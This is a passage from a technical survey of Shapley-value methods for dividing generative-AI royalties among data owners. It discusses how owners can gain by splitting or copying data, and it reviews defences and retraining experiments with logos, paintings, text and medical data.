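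To get this result, Lee and colleagues had to weaken two of the usual axioms. When groups are treated as players, the null player axiom says a group gets zero if adding it never changes the utility of any union of other groups. The new version also requires no change in utility for mixtures of single examples, so fewer groups must get zero. In the two-of-three example, brand B can get a positive value. The usual symmetry axiom gives equal values to any two groups that make the same difference to every union of other groups, whatever their sizes. The new one applies only to groups of equal size whose members match one to one.

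This weakening is unavoidable because the usual group-level versions of the first four axioms already single out the group Shapley value, which violates faithfulness. So the theorem does not show that summed values are right and group values are wrong. Someone who thinks two owners with interchangeable collections should get equal shares, even if one collection is larger, has a reason to reject the weaker symmetry axiom.

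### An older impossibility result

The summed value seems to do something that game theorists had proved impossible. *Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005) studies rules that divide the whole worth of a game among its players. A rule is merging-proof if players never gain by becoming one player, and splitting-proof if a player never gains by becoming several. Knudsen and Østerdal looked for rules that have both properties and are also anonymous, meaning that shares depend on players' contributions and not on their names.

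No anonymous rule is both merging-proof and splitting-proof on all balanced games, which are games where the total can be divided so that every set of players gets at least what it could earn on its own. The proof uses only convex games in which adding a player never reduces the total worth, so the impossibility also holds for that smaller class.

A rule with both properties would have to give a merged player exactly what its members had before. Knudsen and Østerdal take three players with a total worth of 6. Players 1 and 2 are worth 1 each alone and 4 together. Player 3 is worth 2 alone, and 3 together with either of the others. The contradiction takes two steps:

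1. Merge players 1 and 2. This leaves two players worth 4 and 2 alone and 6 together. The same two-player game results if three identical players, worth 2 each with no interaction, merge two of their number. By anonymity those three get 2 each, so the merged pair gets 4. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so in the original game they get 2 each, and player 3 also gets 2.
2. Now merge players 2 and 3 instead. This leaves two players worth 1 and 3 alone and 6 together. The same game results if four identical players, whose total is also 6, merge three of their number. Those four get 1.5 each, so the merged player gets 4.5. But players 2 and 3 had only 4 between them.

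Utilities with diminishing returns are usually not convex, and often not balanced either, so the theorem doesn't cover them as stated. But the argument also works for the duals of the games in it, which have diminishing returns, because merging players before or after taking the dual gives the same game.

Knudsen and Østerdal also show that the Shapley value has neither property, even on convex games. In a game where one, two, three and four identical players are worth 1, 3, 6 and 9, two players get a total of 4.5 if they stay separate and 4.67 if they merge. In a three-player game where one, two and three identical players are worth 1, 2 and 6, two players get a total of 4 if they stay separate and 3.5 if they merge. Both results fit the condition of Lee and colleagues, because the third difference of these worths is zero or negative in the first game and positive in the second.

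A rule can block just merging or just splitting. Dividing the total equally among the players, for example, is merging-proof but rewards splitting. For convex games, one merging-proof rule picks the most equal division that leaves every set of players with at least what it could earn alone.

The impossibility result does not apply to the summed value because the summed value uses more information. The proof relies on two different games becoming identical after a merger, so that the rule must give the same result for both. A brand's summed value still depends on what its images do one at a time and in mixtures with other brands' images, so it can differ between the two games. For the same reason, the summed value avoids a similar theorem by Burnat and Davidson, which shows that no mechanism can both pay every registered identity its exact Shapley value and remove all incentives to use false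 names.

But this only moves the problem from groups to single examples. The point Shapley value is an ordinary anonymous rule for dividing value among examples, so the impossibility applies to it too. Someone who can split or merge individual examples may still gain by doing so.

### Summing rewards volume

When any one image is enough to produce the full utility, summing the Shapley values of individual images gives each owner a share proportional to the number of images they own, as in the earlier case of 30 and 10 near-copies. An owner of 99 images therefore gets 0.99 of the total and an owner of one image gets 0.01. If each owner's images are instead valued as a group, both owners get 0.5.

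It isn't obvious which division is fairer. If the 99 images are frames from one video of a coffee cup, a share of 0.99 is hard to defend. But if 99 photographers each took one picture and later sold them to an agency, their combined share before the sale would have been 0.99. Cutting it to 0.5 seems harsh when only the ownership has changed.

The answer depends on what counts as one example, which the axioms take as given. A book could be treated as one example, as 300 separate pages or as thousands of short passages. An owner who can choose the unit can raise the summed value of their examples without supplying anything new. A developer could prevent this by cutting all text into passages of equal length, but longer works would then earn more even where they repeat what the model could have learned elsewhere.

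With many owners, group values reward volume too. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* derives an approximation for an owner whose dataset stays fixed while the number of owners, I, grows. Apart from a factor that is the same for all owners, the group value is approximately

number of examples × first-order signal

The signal measures how the owner's data differ from other owners' data in ways that affect the utility. The result assumes that the other owners are independent draws from one population, and that the utility depends smoothly on the mix of data but not on the amount.

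This product is additive. If an owner splits its dataset, the products for the two parts add up to the product for the whole, so splitting leaves the leading term almost unchanged. This suggests that the gain from shell companies shrinks relative to an owner's value as the number of owners grows, though perhaps slowly. The leading term is of order log I / I and the error is of order 1/I, so the error shrinks relative to the leading term only as fast as 1/log I, which is about 1/7 for a thousand owners. If an owner's data look like everyone else's, the signal is zero, so there is no leading term to compare the gain with. The proposition about shell companies concerns owners of roughly this kind, so having many owners does not guarantee protection against the attack.

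### Copying one's own data

The owner of the 99 images might have made them by copying the other owner's single image. Summed values would then give 0.99 to the copier and 0.01 to the person who took the picture. Faithfulness does not prevent this because, as Burnat and Davidson point out, it only covers different groupings of a fixed set of examples. With group values, the copier gains nothing here by adding copies under one name, but does gain by registering them under several names.

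It is hard to stop owners from gaining by copying their data. Suppose two owners have identical images and each gets half of the total. One of them then registers a copy under a second name. The utility is the same whichever of the three images is used, so any rule that treats interchangeable players alike and divides a fixed total must give each player a third, and the copier gets two thirds. A defence therefore has to abandon the fixed total, use a utility that distinguishes originals from copies, or recognise copies and stop counting them as separate players.

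Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) take the first route in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. They study utilities with diminishing returns in which a copy adds nothing once the original or another copy is present. In their example, an owner adds 3 if it comes first, 2 on average if one of the two other owners is already present, and 1 if both are. The table shows the results of their formulas for this owner as it registers more copies.

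| Identities | Total Shapley value | Total Banzhaf value | Total leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| very many | close to 3 | close to 0 | 0 |

The owner's total Shapley value rises with each copy towards 3, the utility of the owner's data alone. The more identities the owner has, the more likely one of them is to arrive early, when the data are worth most. The Banzhaf value gives less weight to very small sets of players, so the owner's total stays the same after the first copy and falls with each further one.

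To test this, Han and colleagues trained neural networks on records of forest cover and on two collections of small images, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The copier's share of all payments grew with the number of copies under the Shapley value but not under the Banzhaf value. Leave-one-out effects were erratic, because each depends on a single comparison and training is partly random.

This defence fails if a developer rescales the Banzhaf values to add up to a fixed total, which they do not otherwise do. The argument about identical images then applies again, and the copier gets two thirds.

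### Copying other people's data

The defence also does little against theft. If the second identity in the table belongs to a thief, the original owner's Banzhaf value falls from 2 to 1 and the thief gets the other 1. Lee and colleagues note that the method discourages genuine contributors from copying their own data but leaves room for "pure infringers" who contribute nothing original. Under leave-one-out effects, neither the thief nor the victim would get anything.

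Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, change the utility instead. In their market, sellers supply features for a buyer's forecast, such as recent output from neighbouring wind farms, and each feature is a player. The market scores a set of features by averaging over possible values of the missing ones. The usual method predicts the missing features from the known ones, so a copy gets credit for information that the model takes from the original. Falconer and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal "do" operation, which sets the known features to their values without changing the distribution of the others, so only features that the model itself uses get credit. If a copy is the original plus random noise, as they assume, a linear regression that includes both gives the copy a coefficient of zero, so it earns nothing.

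Falconer and colleagues tested the "do" utility on simulated output from wind farms in South Carolina, where one farm bought data to forecast its output an hour ahead. When one seller added four copies of its feature, the usual method raised that seller's revenue and lowered several others'. With the "do" utility, the copies earned nothing and the seller's revenue stayed the same. They call this strict robustness. Under weak robustness, copying never raises the copier's revenue but can still lower a rival's. The Banzhaf value is only weakly robust, so it doesn't stop a seller who is willing to lose money to hurt a competitor.

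It is not clear how to transfer this defence to training examples. The market trains one model on all the features and then simulates the absence of some of them. Leaving out a brand's images means training a different model, and there is no distribution of missing feature values to average over. The proof also assumes a regression that is linear in its coefficients, and it requires the copy to be noisy, since the regression can't distinguish an exact copy from the original. Even in a feature market, when features are strongly correlated, the method can end up evaluating the model on combinations of values that never occur. Lee and colleagues accept that a "do" utility could be combined with summed values, but note that such a utility is not always available.

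The remaining option is to find the copies. Burnat and Davidson link examples that are identical or very similar, treat each resulting cluster as one player, and replace it with a standard representative before training. They then compute Shapley values, or other semivalues, for the clusters. In tests on synthetic classification tasks, owners who submitted copies and near-copies under false names received 1.74 times what they would have received honestly under ordinary Shapley values, and 0.96 times with clustering.

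That good result depends on the similarity threshold. A threshold that is too loose puts honest owners with similar photographs in one cluster, so they lose value, while one that is too strict misses lightly edited copies. The best setting also differed between images and text. When a cluster contains images from two owners, someone has to decide who gets the money, and similarity doesn't show who came first. The method also can't detect an owner who divides its data among shell companies without copying any of it, because the examples need not be similar. Detecting that requires evidence of ownership, such as linked accounts or identity checks.

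Clustering and summing therefore protect against different attacks, and Burnat and Davidson suggest combining them. A developer could first remove copies and then use summed values for what remains. Lee and colleagues call removing duplicates beforehand an ad hoc remedy, and consider resisting both copying and shell companies an open problem for general utilities. That seems right, but for a few well-identified brands, checking who owns the data may be easier than designing a valuation rule that no one can manipulate.

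### Estimating the summed value directly

To estimate a group's summed value without valuing each member, Lee and colleagues first collect all the terms in the sum that involve the same training set S. The weight on U(S) then depends only on the size of S and on how many of its examples belong to the group. It is positive if the group makes up a larger share of S than of the full data, and negative if it makes up a smaller share. For a group with m of the n examples,

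summed value = (m/n) × [U(all) − U(∅)] + Σ T(s)

where the sum runs over training-set sizes s from 1 to n − 1. The first term simply divides the total by head count. Each T(s) corrects this by measuring whether training sets of size s do better when they contain more of the group.

Most subsets contribute little to T(s). Starbucks has 30 of the 120 logo images, so a random set of 40 images contains about ten from Starbucks, and the probability of a very different number falls off exponentially. If the average utility changes smoothly with the share of Starbucks images, only its slope near ten matters. Apart from a factor close to 1,

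T(40) ≈ 1/4 × 3/4 × [average utility with 11 Starbucks images − average utility with 10]

The fractions are the shares of Starbucks and of the other brands in the full data.

The difference in brackets is small, so noise could easily hide it if the two averages were estimated from separate random samples. The algorithm therefore uses paired samples. It draws 39 images, ten of them from Starbucks, and trains one model on these plus another Starbucks image and a second model on the same 39 plus an image from a different brand. Much of the random variation cancels because the two sets differ in only one image. For very small training sets the approximation is poor, so the algorithm instead averages the utility over samples for every possible number of Starbucks images.

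For a fixed accuracy, the number of pairs needed at each size grows only with powers of log n. There are n − 1 sizes, so the total is about n utility evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. The best existing methods also need about n evaluations to estimate all the point values with a given overall error. But adding up m of these estimates can increase the error by a factor of √m. Offsetting that increase takes m times as many evaluations, or about n² in total if the group is a fixed share of the data.

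The guarantee requires that the utility be bounded and that the effect of one example shrink at least as fast as 1/s. Interactions between swaps of examples must shrink even faster. Lee and colleagues prove this last condition for influence-function approximations with convex losses. They also prove it for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, if the loss is smooth enough and the learning rate falls suitably as the dataset grows. It is less certain that fine-tuning an image generator on a few dozen photographs meets these conditions.

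They compared the algorithm with seven others on artificial games with 64, 128 and 256 players, where a formula gives the true values. With 20,000 utility evaluations per algorithm, theirs had the lowest average error at every size. An evaluation takes almost no time in an artificial game, but for a generator it requires training a model. Valuing Starbucks alone would take about 240 models, even with only one pair at each of the 119 sizes, whereas sixteen models are enough to calculate the exact group values of all four brands.

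## Retraining experiments with a few owners: brands, painters and text sources

Exact group Shapley values are practical to compute when there are only four or five owners. Wang and colleagues designed a royalty scheme for this case and tested it on brands, painters and collections of text. They expect it to work best when a few owners hold the copyrighted data, because a very small owner's share would be tiny and noisy.

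### The Shapley Royalty Share

The utility is again the log-likelihood of the finished output, given the user's prompt if there was one. An owner's fraction of the payment is its Shapley Royalty Share:

share(i) = φ(i) / Σ φ(j)

The sum runs over all owners, and negative values count as zero in both the numerator and the denominator. If a user pays a dollar for a picture and Starbucks has a share of 0.6, Starbucks receives 60 cents, before any cut for the developer.

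Setting negative values to zero means that no owner ever owes money, but it also changes the other owners' shares. Suppose three owners have values of 6, 4 and −2. Without the rule, their shares would be 75%, 50% and −25%. With it, they are 60%, 40% and 0%, because the values are divided by 10, even though the three owners together raised the log-likelihood by only 8. The rule also breaks linearity. An owner whose data add 2 to the log-likelihood of one picture and subtract 2 from that of the next is paid for the first and loses nothing on the second. Random error can also earn an owner money, because estimates that fall below zero are not deducted.

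A service that sells millions of pictures a day can't calculate the shares for each one. Wang and colleagues suggest calculating them for a random sample, averaging them, and multiplying by the day's income. This is right on average if the price of a picture is unrelated to who gets the credit, as with a flat price. But averaging shares gives every picture equal weight, however much the owners contributed to it. If two owners have values of 9 and 1 for one picture and 0.1 each for another, their average shares are 70% and 30%. Adding up the values before dividing gives 89% and 11%, because the owners contributed little to the second picture and it hardly affects the totals.

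### How the models were trained and scored

For the painters, Wang and colleagues used WikiArt, a collection of about 80,000 artworks by more than 1,000 artists. They set aside paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt as the data of four owners and trained a base model on the other artists' work. For the four logo brands, they trained the base model on other brands in FlickrLogo-27, which has images of 27 brands. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each training image had a caption naming its owner, such as "A logo by" followed by the company's name.

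Farchy and Blain (2025), in *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*, a report to France's advisory council on copyright, describe the procedure differently. They say the developer fine-tunes one model on A's data, then B's, then C's, and repeats this in other orders. That would be a different method, because a model that learns from A last generally differs from one that learns from A first. The utility would then depend on the order as well as on who is in the set, whereas the Shapley formula needs one utility for each set. Wang and colleagues define that utility by training on the combined data.

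The likelihood of a picture is also hard to measure. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it step by step. In the last step, it samples the finished picture from a narrow bell curve around a nearly finished one. Wang and colleagues generated 20 nearly finished pictures and averaged the probability density of reaching the target from each. Because the bell curve is narrow, the picture closest to the target accounts for almost all of the average. The utility is therefore nearer to a measure of the model's best attempt out of 20 than to a true log-likelihood, and it is probably noisy. Averaging each share over 20 target pictures reduces the noise.

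### Results for paintings, logos and fish

In both image experiments, the owner whose work the target resembled had the highest share, whether the target was an original painting or logo or a generated one. When a prompt asked for a combination of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, credit went to the painters whose styles went into the picture.

These were fairly easy cases. The prompt named the owner, and so did the captions in that owner's training data.

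Wang and colleagues tested whether the shares could rank four groups of CIFAR-100 images: aquarium fish, other fish, aquatic mammals and furniture. With pictures of aquarium fish as the target, the shares decreased in that order, from aquarium fish to furniture. A simple measure of visual similarity might well have produced the same ranking, so the test shows that the shares are sensible but not that they are worth the retraining.

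### Results for text

The text experiment used a language model with 410 million parameters from the Pythia family. Wang and colleagues pretrained it on Pile-CC, a general collection of web pages, then fine-tuned it on combinations of five sources: PubMed Abstracts and PubMed Central (both medical research), Wikipedia, GitHub (code), and EuroParl (multilingual speeches from the European Parliament). The results are raw Shapley values, not shares.

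| Text whose likelihood they measured | Shapley values of the five sources |
|---|---|
| A PubMed abstract on spine movement | PubMed Abstracts highest, PubMed Central also high, Wikipedia slightly positive, EuroParl negative |
| Medical text from NIH ExPorter | PubMed Abstracts and PubMed Central highest |
| A Swedish speech from EuroParl | EuroParl high, all others close to zero |
| Stack Exchange, which has a lot of code | GitHub highest |
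| Simple maths exercises | Wikipedia positive, all others very low or negative |

EuroParl's negative value means that adding it to the training data made the medical abstract less likely under the model, on average over the combinations of other sources. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its large amount of foreign-language text. EuroParl had nearly all the value for the Swedish speech, so the negative value doesn't show that its data is bad. A small model that trains on speeches in many languages probably gets worse at predicting English medical prose, so the size of the penalty may depend on the length of the fine-tuning as much as on EuroParl. Under the royalty formula, EuroParl would get nothing for the abstract.

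None of the five sources contained NIH ExPorter, and the two medical sources shared the credit for it. The values don't show whether these two sources were interchangeable, as when two owners hold the same data, or complementary. Wang and colleagues don't report scores for models trained on just one of the two.

They also tried an owner whose collection had equal amounts of text from EuroParl, FreeLaw and NIH ExPorter. For the medical abstract, this owner's value was much higher than that of an owner with EuroParl alone, presumably because of the medical text. A single value for the whole collection doesn't show that one part was probably useful and another harmful. An owner who knew this could raise its royalties by withdrawing the EuroParl text.

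### Logos that no owner supplied

Wang and colleagues also prompted the logo model for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, although neither company was among the four owners. The shares of Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues consider this a good result because no owner gets a disproportionate payment for a logo that none of them supplied. But a royalty scheme based on these shares would pay Coca-Cola nothing for a Coca-Cola logo, while each of the four companies would get about 25 cents of every dollar.

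Shares have to add up to one however much the owners contributed. If the four brands each raise the log-likelihood by the same amount, each has a share of 25%, whether that amount is 10 or 0.01. Together, the four make the picture more than 10¹⁷ times as likely in the first case, and only about 4% more likely in the second.

It's unclear what the uniform shares mean. Any collection of logo images may teach a model something about logos in general, in which case each of the four brands contributed a little. But the brands may also have contributed nothing. If the true values were all zero and the estimates contained only random errors that varied from picture to picture, setting negative estimates to zero and averaging over 20 pictures would also give each brand a share of about a quarter.

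The maths exercises in the text experiment were a similar case. The raw values were more informative than shares there, because they showed that most sources contributed little or did harm. Converting them into shares would give Wikipedia most of the payment, however little it had helped.

The developer could partly remedy this without extra training by publishing the total, U(all) − U(∅), next to the shares, since both models are already among the sixteen. It could also withhold royalties when the total is below some minimum. Choosing that minimum would still require deciding how much money a gain in log-likelihood is worth.

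### Why efficiency loses its meaning

Efficiency guarantees that Shapley values add up to the total gain in log-likelihood, but the owners want to divide the money users pay. Nobody knows how much revenue each combination of owners could have earned without the others. Wang and colleagues use log-likelihood in place of this unknown revenue and keep only the ratios between the Shapley values.

Once that happens, efficiency no longer favours the Shapley value, because any set of positive numbers adds up to one when divided by its sum. Farchy and Blain give an invented example with three owners. Alone, A, B and C have utilities of 50, 40 and 30. A with either of the others has 80, B and C together have 60, and all three have 100. The Shapley values are 45, 30 and 25. (Farchy and Blain print 42.5, 32.5 and 25 because of two arithmetic slips.) The leave-one-out effects are 40, 20 and 20, which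 add up to only 80, but as ratios they divide a full $100 into $50, $25 and $25. Anyone who prefers the Shapley division needs another reason, such as its treatment of duplicates.

Lee and colleagues keep the ratio but compute it from summed values, so that brands can't gain by splitting. Their version divides the dollar differently but still pays out all of it when no owner mattered.

Shares can be used to divide a fund, but not to set its size. Farchy and Blain would base the size on the AI system's intended purpose. Rates would be lowest for general-purpose models, higher for specialised cultural models, and highest for models whose output competes with human work. They consider attribution methods more promising for the later step of dividing the money among works and rightholders.

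### What the base model hides

In the Coca-Cola test, the most useful data probably did not belong to any of the players. The base model had already learned from other brands in FlickrLogo-27, probably including Coca-Cola and DHL. Before that, Stable Diffusion had been trained on LAION-2B-en, a huge collection of captioned web images. Only the data used in fine-tuning count as players, so no player gets credit for what the model learned earlier.

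There is a reasonable argument for leaving the base model out. Wang and colleagues suggest using a model trained only on public-domain data as the baseline, so that owners share the value their data add to what was already free. Stable Diffusion doesn't meet this condition, and its training images almost certainly included Starbucks logos. An owner like Starbucks gets nothing for the images used in pretraining, and its fine-tuning images are worth less because the model has already learned part of what it would learn from them.

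This can distort the shares as well as shrink the total. Suppose two illustrators, one famous and one unknown, would each raise a picture's log-likelihood by 100 over that of a model trained on neither's work. If pretraining on web images has already supplied 80 of the famous illustrator's 100 and none of the other's, their values in fine-tuning are 20 and 100. The famous illustrator's share falls from a half to a sixth, although both contribute equally to the picture's log-likelihood under the finished model.

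The text experiment had less of this problem because its base model was trained on general web pages. But those pages may contain copies of Wikipedia articles or medical abstracts.

Treating the owners of pretraining data as players would mean pretraining a separate model for every combination of owners. Farchy and Blain consider attribution by retraining unworkable for general-purpose models, where a single dataset rarely has a decisive effect and the calculation could use up the money to be shared. They are more hopeful about specialised models that use a few well-identified catalogues. Zhang, in *GenAI Systems Should Implement Contribution-Aware Revenue Sharing for Data Providers*, calls for methods that cover all stages of training, including pretraining, fine-tuning and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. Zhang also proposes dividing revenue by normalised influence,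 so a provider with 20% of the influence on outputs that earn $10 would receive $2. Without methods that cover all stages, that 20% would reflect only the stage that was measured.

### The developer as a player

In the basic scheme, the developer decides what fraction of revenue to pass on to the owners. As an alternative, Wang and colleagues make the developer a player too. A set that includes the developer has the utility of the owners' data in it, and any other set has a utility of zero because nobody else can train the model. They tried this for a painting in Van Gogh's style and a logo for Sprite, and the developer's share was much larger than any owner's in both cases.

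This result follows almost entirely from the set-up, though they find it intuitive because the developer's work is foundational. Every gain requires the developer, so no owner can have a higher value than the developer unless some of the data do harm. The calculation doesn't include what the developer spent on computers or engineers.

What does affect the developer's share is how the owners' data combine. The developer's value is the average utility of the data that arrive before it does, and it is equally likely to arrive after none, one, two, three or all four owners. If the base model's utility is zero and the owners are interchangeable, this gives:

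| How the four owners' data combine | Developer's share | Each owner's share |
|---|---|---|
| Any one owner's data are enough | 80% | 5% |
| Each owner adds a quarter of the total | 50% | 12.5% |
| The model needs all four | 20% | 20% |

With diminishing returns, the developer gets more than half. Without the developer as a player, each owner would get 25% in all three rows. Including the developer therefore makes it possible to distinguish redundant data from indispensable data, which ordinary group values do not. The developer's larger share makes some sense as a picture of bargaining, since a developer who can do without any one owner is in a strong position.

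The percentages also depend on the utility assigned to having no model. In the table, this equals the base model's utility, so the developer gets no credit for the base model. A lower value would raise the developer's share, but there is no natural log-likelihood for having no model.

### Models, prompts and human effort as players

In *AME*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026) include base models, prompts and model builders' effort as well as training data. They tested their framework on a pipeline that combines three styles: the face of a man called Alex, claymation, and an "ancient" style. Each style had ten training images. A builder merged the three models trained on these images, and the merged model then generated the finished picture from a prompt.

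AME calculates Shapley values separately for each stage of this pipeline and gives less weight to stages further from the finished picture. The utility of a set of contributors is the average similarity between the pictures they can produce and the finished one. If only the training images are present, for example, the utility is their similarity to the finished picture. Shi and colleagues measure similarity with CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers that are close together for similar images. They don't retrain for every set.

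CLIP gives even unrelated pictures a similarity above zero, so a contributor can get credit for a picture it had nothing to do with, as the four brands did for the Coca-Cola logo. In one test picture, the claymation style was almost absent, and 98 of the 100 volunteers who rated the contributors said that the claymation model had almost no influence. Ordinary Shapley values still gave it 0.050 of the credit for its stage. AME therefore adds a penalty. If a contributor alone has a similarity below 0.5, AME counts only 1/101 of its gains from joining small sets of players. This reduced the claymation model's credit to 0.012, close to the volunteers' average of 0.010. AME and the volunteers both gave most of the credit for that stage to the builder's effort (0.643 and 0.620).

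The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shi and colleagues used human ratings to choose the threshold and the penalty, and searched for the best settings on this same picture. The volunteers also judged influence by looking at sample outputs, which may not show how retraining without a contributor would change the model. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for such judgements. With the penalty, the values also no longer add up to the utility of the whole stage, so AME rescales them to add up to one, which brings back the problem with ratios.

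AME partly solves the base-model limit. The supplier of a base model can now receive a share, but AME cannot pass that share on to the people whose pictures were used in pretraining unless they are players in a stage of their own.

### Payment schemes in 2026

No payment scheme operating in 2026 appears to rely on group Shapley values. Shi and colleagues ran their scheme only on a test blockchain and in simulations. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Chaimanowong (2026) considers Shapley values practical only for sharing revenue among a few major data providers, because the values take so much computation.

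Image banks use a simpler rule. Shutterstock pays contributors in proportion to the number of images they supplied, regardless of what the model learned from them. Farchy and Blain cite a 2023 estimate of $0.0078 per image every six months.

The music industry is moving towards paying creators according to their influence on AI-generated music. In July 2026, SOCAN, which collects royalties for Canadian songwriters, composers and publishers, announced a partnership with Musical AI, a company whose software estimates how much each source influenced a generated track. According to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026), creators have to opt in, and the software's reports can be used in royalty calculations. Judging by the title of Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026), the payments are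 still to come.

Other companies have similar plans. Warner Music has agreed to buy the attribution company Sureel AI, according to RTTNews' *Warner Music Group To Buy Sureel AI*. In July 2026, Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution announced that they would use Sureel's tracking to bring independent artists revenue from AI-generated content. The head of Neutune, a South Korean start-up, told Pyo (2026), in *[INTERVIEW] Korean startup targets 'legal AI music' via copyright tracking*, that the technology for measuring contributions is ready but consent and licensing remain unresolved.

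Influence can be measured with a similarity score instead of a Shapley value, or with an approximation of the kind proposed in *Computational Copyright*, which adapted the royalty models of Spotify and YouTube to AI-generated music. Farchy and Blain report that this approximation had a correlation of only about 30% with the results of retraining on subsets of the data. Exact group Shapley values are infeasible for SOCAN if every member is a player, because it has more than 200,000 members.

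For now, most creators earn little, whichever method is used. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2025) analysed 73 public data deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. They found that most of the value went to aggregators, while documented royalties for creators rounded to zero. Jiachen Wang, who was first author on the Shapley Royalty Share proposal, also co-wrote this paper.

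## Regrouping experiments: the same data divided in different ways

Wang and colleagues calculated royalty shares from a single grouping, with one group per brand. Lee and colleagues' proposition about shell companies identifies when an owner gains by splitting, but not how much. In three experiments, they tested how much such shares depend on the grouping by changing only the grouping and keeping the training data and learning algorithm fixed.

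### A classifier with two owners

The simplest experiment uses 200 artificial data points from two classes. Owner A has 100 points and keeps them in one group. Owner B has the other 100 and splits them into one, two, three or four groups. The utility is the accuracy of a logistic regression on 200 new points. A training set with only one class gets a utility of 1/2, the accuracy of guessing.

A's group value fell each time B split its data further, while A's summed value stayed the same. Repeated runs with different random draws showed the same trend.

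The size of the effect is easy to work out, because the centres of the two classes are six standard deviations apart. The best possible classifier is right 99.9% of the time, and 25 points are enough to come close to that. Any one group is therefore enough, and the groups share a total gain of about 0.5 equally:

| Groups that B registers | A's group value | B's total group value | Summed value of each owner |
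|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Splitting raises B's total value so much here because each fragment of its data can replace all the rest. Burnat and Davidson used a harder task, with four classes and eight providers of 60 examples each. A provider that split its data among two, three or four accounts received 1.37, 1.60 or 1.78 times its original group value. If any one account's data had been enough to learn the task, the figures would have been 1.78, 2.40 and 2.91. The measured gains are smaller, presumably because the model can learn only part of the task from an account with 15 or 20 examples.

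### Splitting two of the four logo brands

For the logo experiment, Lee and colleagues mostly followed the set-up of Wang and colleagues, using the same four brands and a base model tuned on the other 23 brands in FlickrLogo-27. They generated 20 logos for each of the four brands from a prompt naming the brand, and used the average log-likelihood of these logos as the utility.

In the first grouping, each brand's 30 images form one group. In the second, Google's images form a group of 20 and a group of 10, as do Sprite's, so there are six groups. Each brand still supplies the same 30 images.

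When shares were based on group values, the split substantially raised the totals of Google and Sprite and lowered those of the other two brands. Google and Sprite ended up with larger shares than Vodafone for logos generated from Vodafone's own prompt. When shares were based on summed values, the split barely changed the results.

If only Vodafone's images had made the Vodafone logos more likely, the other brands would have had values of zero, and splitting them would not have caused the reversal on Vodafone's prompt. Much of the credit therefore probably went to something that several brands could supply, such as the general look of the photographs in this collection.

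Suppose, for example, that training on any of the images raises the log-likelihood of a Vodafone logo by 12, and that only Vodafone's images add another 1.

| Brand | Group value, four groups | Total group value, six groups | Summed value, either grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Sprite | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Starbucks | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The groups divide the shared 12 equally, so Google gets a quarter with four groups and a third with six. In this simple model, Google overtakes Vodafone only if Vodafone's own part is less than a sixth of the shared part. A brand whose images contribute something large and distinctive is therefore fairly safe from being overtaken by a brand that uses shell companies.

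If Vodafone and Starbucks also split in two, there would be eight groups, and each brand's total value would return to what it was before any splits. The developer would then need 256 models instead of 16 to compute exact group values.

Lee and colleagues ran the logo experiment once and present the results as bar charts without printed numbers. One sample for the summed values took nearly 30 hours on their hardware, including fine-tuning and scoring, so they used only two samples. Random error could therefore explain part of the movement in the group-based shares, although the shares moved in the direction the theory predicts for data with diminishing returns.

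Google's summed value adds up the point values of its 30 images, so splitting them into groups of 20 and 10 cannot change the total. Any difference between the two groupings must be estimation error. The stability of the summed shares therefore shows that the errors were small, which is useful to know with only two samples. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the well-trained base model, which keeps fine-tuning results from varying much between runs.

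### Seven groupings of the same patients

The grouping matters even when nobody is cheating. An analyst who wants to know which patients were most useful for training a medical model has to choose whether to group them by age, by sex, or by both. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on a standard dataset that records ten features for each of 442 people with diabetes. The task is to predict how far the disease will progress in a year.

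They trained ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, on 350 patients and tested it on the other 92. The utility is the negative mean squared error. For the empty training set, they used the error of a model that predicts the test patients' average for everyone.

The seven groupings use sex, age and body mass index alone and in every combination, with age and body mass index each divided into three bands. Grouping by sex alone gives two groups, and using all three variables gives 18. Exact group values for 18 groups require 262,144 regressions, which is feasible because each is fast. Lee and colleagues estimated the summed values by sampling and repeated this 30 times.

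Each grouping divides the patients into different groups, so the group values are not directly comparable across groupings. Lee and colleagues therefore added up the values of all groups in a category. When patients are grouped by sex and age, for example, the total for young patients is the value of young men plus the value of young women. When they are grouped by all three variables, the total covers six groups. Four of the seven groupings divide patients by age, so each age band has four totals to compare.

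With group values, the young, middle and old bands each ranked first under at least one grouping. With summed values, the young band always ranked first.

This is better evidence of sensitivity to grouping than the logo experiment, because the group values are exact, so sampling error can't explain why they change. Each age band also splits into the same number of groups, so no band gains simply by having more players. But if three bands of similar patients are about equally useful, a small change in value is enough to reorder them.

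The dividends d(T) explain why the totals move. A category's total under a given grouping is

Σ d(T) × (number of the category's groups with a patient in T) / g(T)

Suppose an interaction involves two young men, one young woman and one old man. The young band's share of it depends on the grouping:

| Grouping | Groups involved | Young band's share |
|---|---|---|
| By age | 2 | 1/2 |
| By sex and age | 3 | 2/3 |
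| Every patient separately | 4 | 3/4 |

The last row is the summed value, which is the total of the group values when each patient is a separate group. Summed values are stable because they always use this grouping, whatever labels the analyst later gives the patients. The young band contains the same patients in all four groupings by age, so its summed value is the same each time, and its four first places count as one finding.

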